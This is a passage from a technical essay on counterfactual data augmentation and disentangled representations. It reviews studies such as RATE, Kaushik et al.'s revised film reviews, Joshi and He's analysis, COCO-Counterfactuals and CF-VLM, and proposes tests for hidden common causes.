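Language models make similar mistakes when they rewrite text. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used rewrites to study reward models, which score a language model's answers. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change whether each review began with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, presumably because of the corrected spelling rather than the consonant.

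The researchers corrected for this by rewriting the text a second time, back to a vowel, and comparing the two rewrites. Both lacked typos and scored −5.6. Across the dataset, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel stayed near zero however many typos they added, while the estimate from single rewrites became increasingly wrong.

The correction assumes that a rewrite has the same side effects in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to the attribute's effect. Redrawn travel violates the first assumption. If each edit redraws travel to match the new colour, comparing a first edit with its reversal still gives a direction 42 degrees from u.

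### Counterfactually revised text

Counterfactual training examples can weaken a correlation that nobody has identified. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowdworkers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. In the original reviews, "horror" predicted a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The revised reviews keep the film's genre, so "horror" appears with both labels when the original and revised reviews are combined, and it stops predicting either.

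The table compares training sets of equal size for a small recurrent network and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Recurrent network: original / revised test reviews | BERT: original / revised test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 revised | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |

BERT trained on the combined set was also 3.6 to 5.1 points more accurate on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp data. This is better evidence than the gain on revised reviews that BERT relied less on film genres, because crowdworkers wrote the revisions for both training and testing and may have repeated the same habits.

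Those habits introduced new correlations. A recurrent network trained only on revised reviews correctly classified 89.1% of revised reviews but only 62.5% of original ones. BERT could also learn to tell revised reviews from original ones with 77.3% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The workers had revised reviews in both directions, so knowing that a review was revised did not reveal its sentiment, but the workers' favourite way of making praise sound sarcastic could reveal it.

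Two workers who revised the same review often changed different parts of it. On average, both workers changed only 25.5% of the places that either one changed. Many reviews therefore seem to express sentiment in more places than any single revision changes.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) shows that training on counterfactual pairs can suppress a useful feature in the same way it suppresses a misleading one. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "The two children are eating something" follows from a picture caption about two children eating pizza, and an editor can reverse the answer by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both answers, so a simple classifier learns to give it no weight and will fail when another example changes "two" to "three".

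Joshi and He proved for a linear model that edits to a small enough share of the useful features can make it worse than ordinary training. They then trained the language model RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time and tested it on different types of edit:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantities | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
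| Pairs with replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Pairs with inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |

Training on counterfactual pairs with one type of edit helped on that type and hurt on the others. Pairs made by replacing phrases, a broader category of edit, transferred better. Accuracy on a different dataset rose when Joshi and He added more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed.

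Sentences with "no" or "not" were already more likely to be contradictions, and adding the edited examples also strengthened this correlation. On sentences that contained a negation but were not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the counterfactual data, compared with 63.3% after training on as many ordinary examples.

Stronger pretrained models benefited less. On the different dataset, counterfactual data made no clear difference to BERT's accuracy and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) likewise found that counterfactual data had no advantage over a similar amount of ordinary data. It also found that the gain from adding edited examples was associated with a greater variety of word sequences.

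Variety may matter more than precision for robustness. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) generated freer rewrites instead of minimal ones, and classifiers trained on them beat those trained on Kaushik and colleagues' revisions in most tests on unfamiliar data. But a freer rewrite is more likely to change several factors at once, so the data that make a classifier most robust may be poorly suited to measuring or isolating one factor's direction. All these experiments measured accuracy, so they do not show whether the factors became more separable in the classifiers' representations.

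### Fine-tuning on generated images

*COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) added 20,892 generated counterfactual examples to the training data of a vision-language model, which relates images to text. This improved the model's ability to match images with captions, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Keeping only the examples that people had labelled correctly gave similar results. The gain may not have required exact counterfactuals, but the filter also reduced the amount of data, which could have hidden a benefit from using more exact examples.

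In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with two losses that use generated images. One loss lowers the match between an original caption and an image with a crucial detail edited. The other requires an original image and caption to match better than an edited image and its edited caption.

The second loss is odd because the edited image and its caption also belong together. Only the edited pair has a generated image, so a network can reduce the loss by learning to recognise generated images. The same shortcut would reduce the first loss. Editing in both directions would not help, because training always favours the original image over the edited one.

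Accuracy on ARO, a benchmark of relations and attributes, was as follows:

| Fine-tuning | CLIP | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.2% | 86.8% |
| With altered captions only | Not reported | 87.5% |
| With the counterfactual losses | 89.4% | 93.2% |

The shortcut probably does not explain these gains, because in ARO a model chooses between captions for the same image. But the counterfactual samples doubled the training data, and a much larger language model wrote their captions. A fairer control would use the same number of generated images but keep their meaning unchanged, for example by regenerating a red apple as a red apple.

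### Tests that separate the explanations

A readout that relies on the wrong factor loses accuracy when the correlation is reversed at test time. In the running example, accuracy falls from 90% to 59%. Funke and colleagues propose accuracy under such a shift as a measure of disentanglement, because most other measures assume uncorrelated factors. The drop in accuracy could come from the representation or from the readout, and fitting a new readout on balanced data can show which. In the example, the new readout would point along u and reach 84%, which would show that the original readout was at fault.

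A stable score is not conclusive either. The network that stores colour along u or w, depending on travel, would pass the test at every correlation even though it has no constant direction for colour.

Holding out combinations of factors during training tests whether a network can handle pairings it hasn't seen. Träuble and colleagues examined a model whose two coordinates both mixed size and viewing angle. The model could reconstruct large objects at small angles, a combination excluded from training, and its representations of these objects extended the grid formed by the training images. Success on new combinations is evidence that changes to the factors combine in a regular way, which matters for whether each factor has a constant direction, but it doesn't show that each factor has its own coordinate.

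Researchers could test whether the geometry reflects correlations by training otherwise identical networks with correlations between colour and travel of 0.9, 0 and −0.9, then measuring the colour and travel directions in each network with the same clean pairs. If the geometry reflects co-occurrence, as it does in word-vector models, the dot product of the two directions should change sign with the correlation. If counterfactual training removes this influence, the dot product should stay the same. The comparison has to use the angle between the two directions within each network, because separately trained networks may not share coordinates.

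Varying the correlation in the evaluation data while keeping the network fixed tests the measuring method. Reber and colleagues did this when estimating how a review's length affects a sentiment classifier. As they strengthened the correlation between length and positive sentiment, the simple difference in means changed greatly, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero. Because the classifier never changed, any change in an estimate of its average response had to come from the data or the method. A stable estimate can still be wrong if the same faulty editor rewrites every dataset.

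Sham edits check for traces of editing. The researcher puts an image or text through the whole editing process without changing the factor, for example by repainting a red object in the same red. If the representation moves along the supposed colour direction, that direction includes part of the trace. Sham edits complement the wrong-object and random edits that Liu and Chen used as controls, but they cannot reveal side effects that occur only when the factor changes. For example, a generator that redraws travel to match a new colour may leave travel alone when the colour stays red.

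Xia and colleagues also test whether reversing an edit restores the original image. The restored images were closer to the originals with separate guidance weights than with ordinary guidance. The test detects lost detail and accumulated exaggeration, but an editor that always flips colour and travel together would pass perfectly, because the second edit would undo both changes.

### Hidden common causes

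All these tests require researchers to know which correlations to break. Suppose two cameras supply the images, and the one that films most of the red objects produces darker pictures. Balancing colour against direction of travel leaves colour correlated with brightness, so the difference between the class means still includes a component for brightness. Counterfactual pairs have an advantage here, because an edit that changes only colour avoids the problem even if nobody has noticed that the cameras differ. But a generator trained on the same images may darken the scene whenever it paints an object red. New test images from the same two cameras would not expose the error.

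To separate colour from brightness, a network needs examples in which one changes without the other. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic. Researchers could film red and blue objects with both cameras, or edit brightness without changing colour.

If the common cause appears in the data, training can penalise its influence directly. *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation* (Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to music recommendations. A recommender learns from records of the songs an earlier system selected for each user, so a song's incidental properties may correlate with the tastes of the users who were shown it. The method rewards a song's representation for predicting the user's response and penalises it for containing information about the user. A strong penalty could also remove information about properties that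 affect the response, but the paper proves that a weak enough penalty does not, under assumptions that include an observed common cause.

In a test with millions of Spotify users, the new model performed about as well as the existing one on recorded data but substantially increased listeners' engagement when it chose songs live. The recorded data had the same correlations as the training data, so testing on that data could not reveal the difference. The method doesn't need counterfactual pairs, but it cannot penalise a common cause that nobody recorded.
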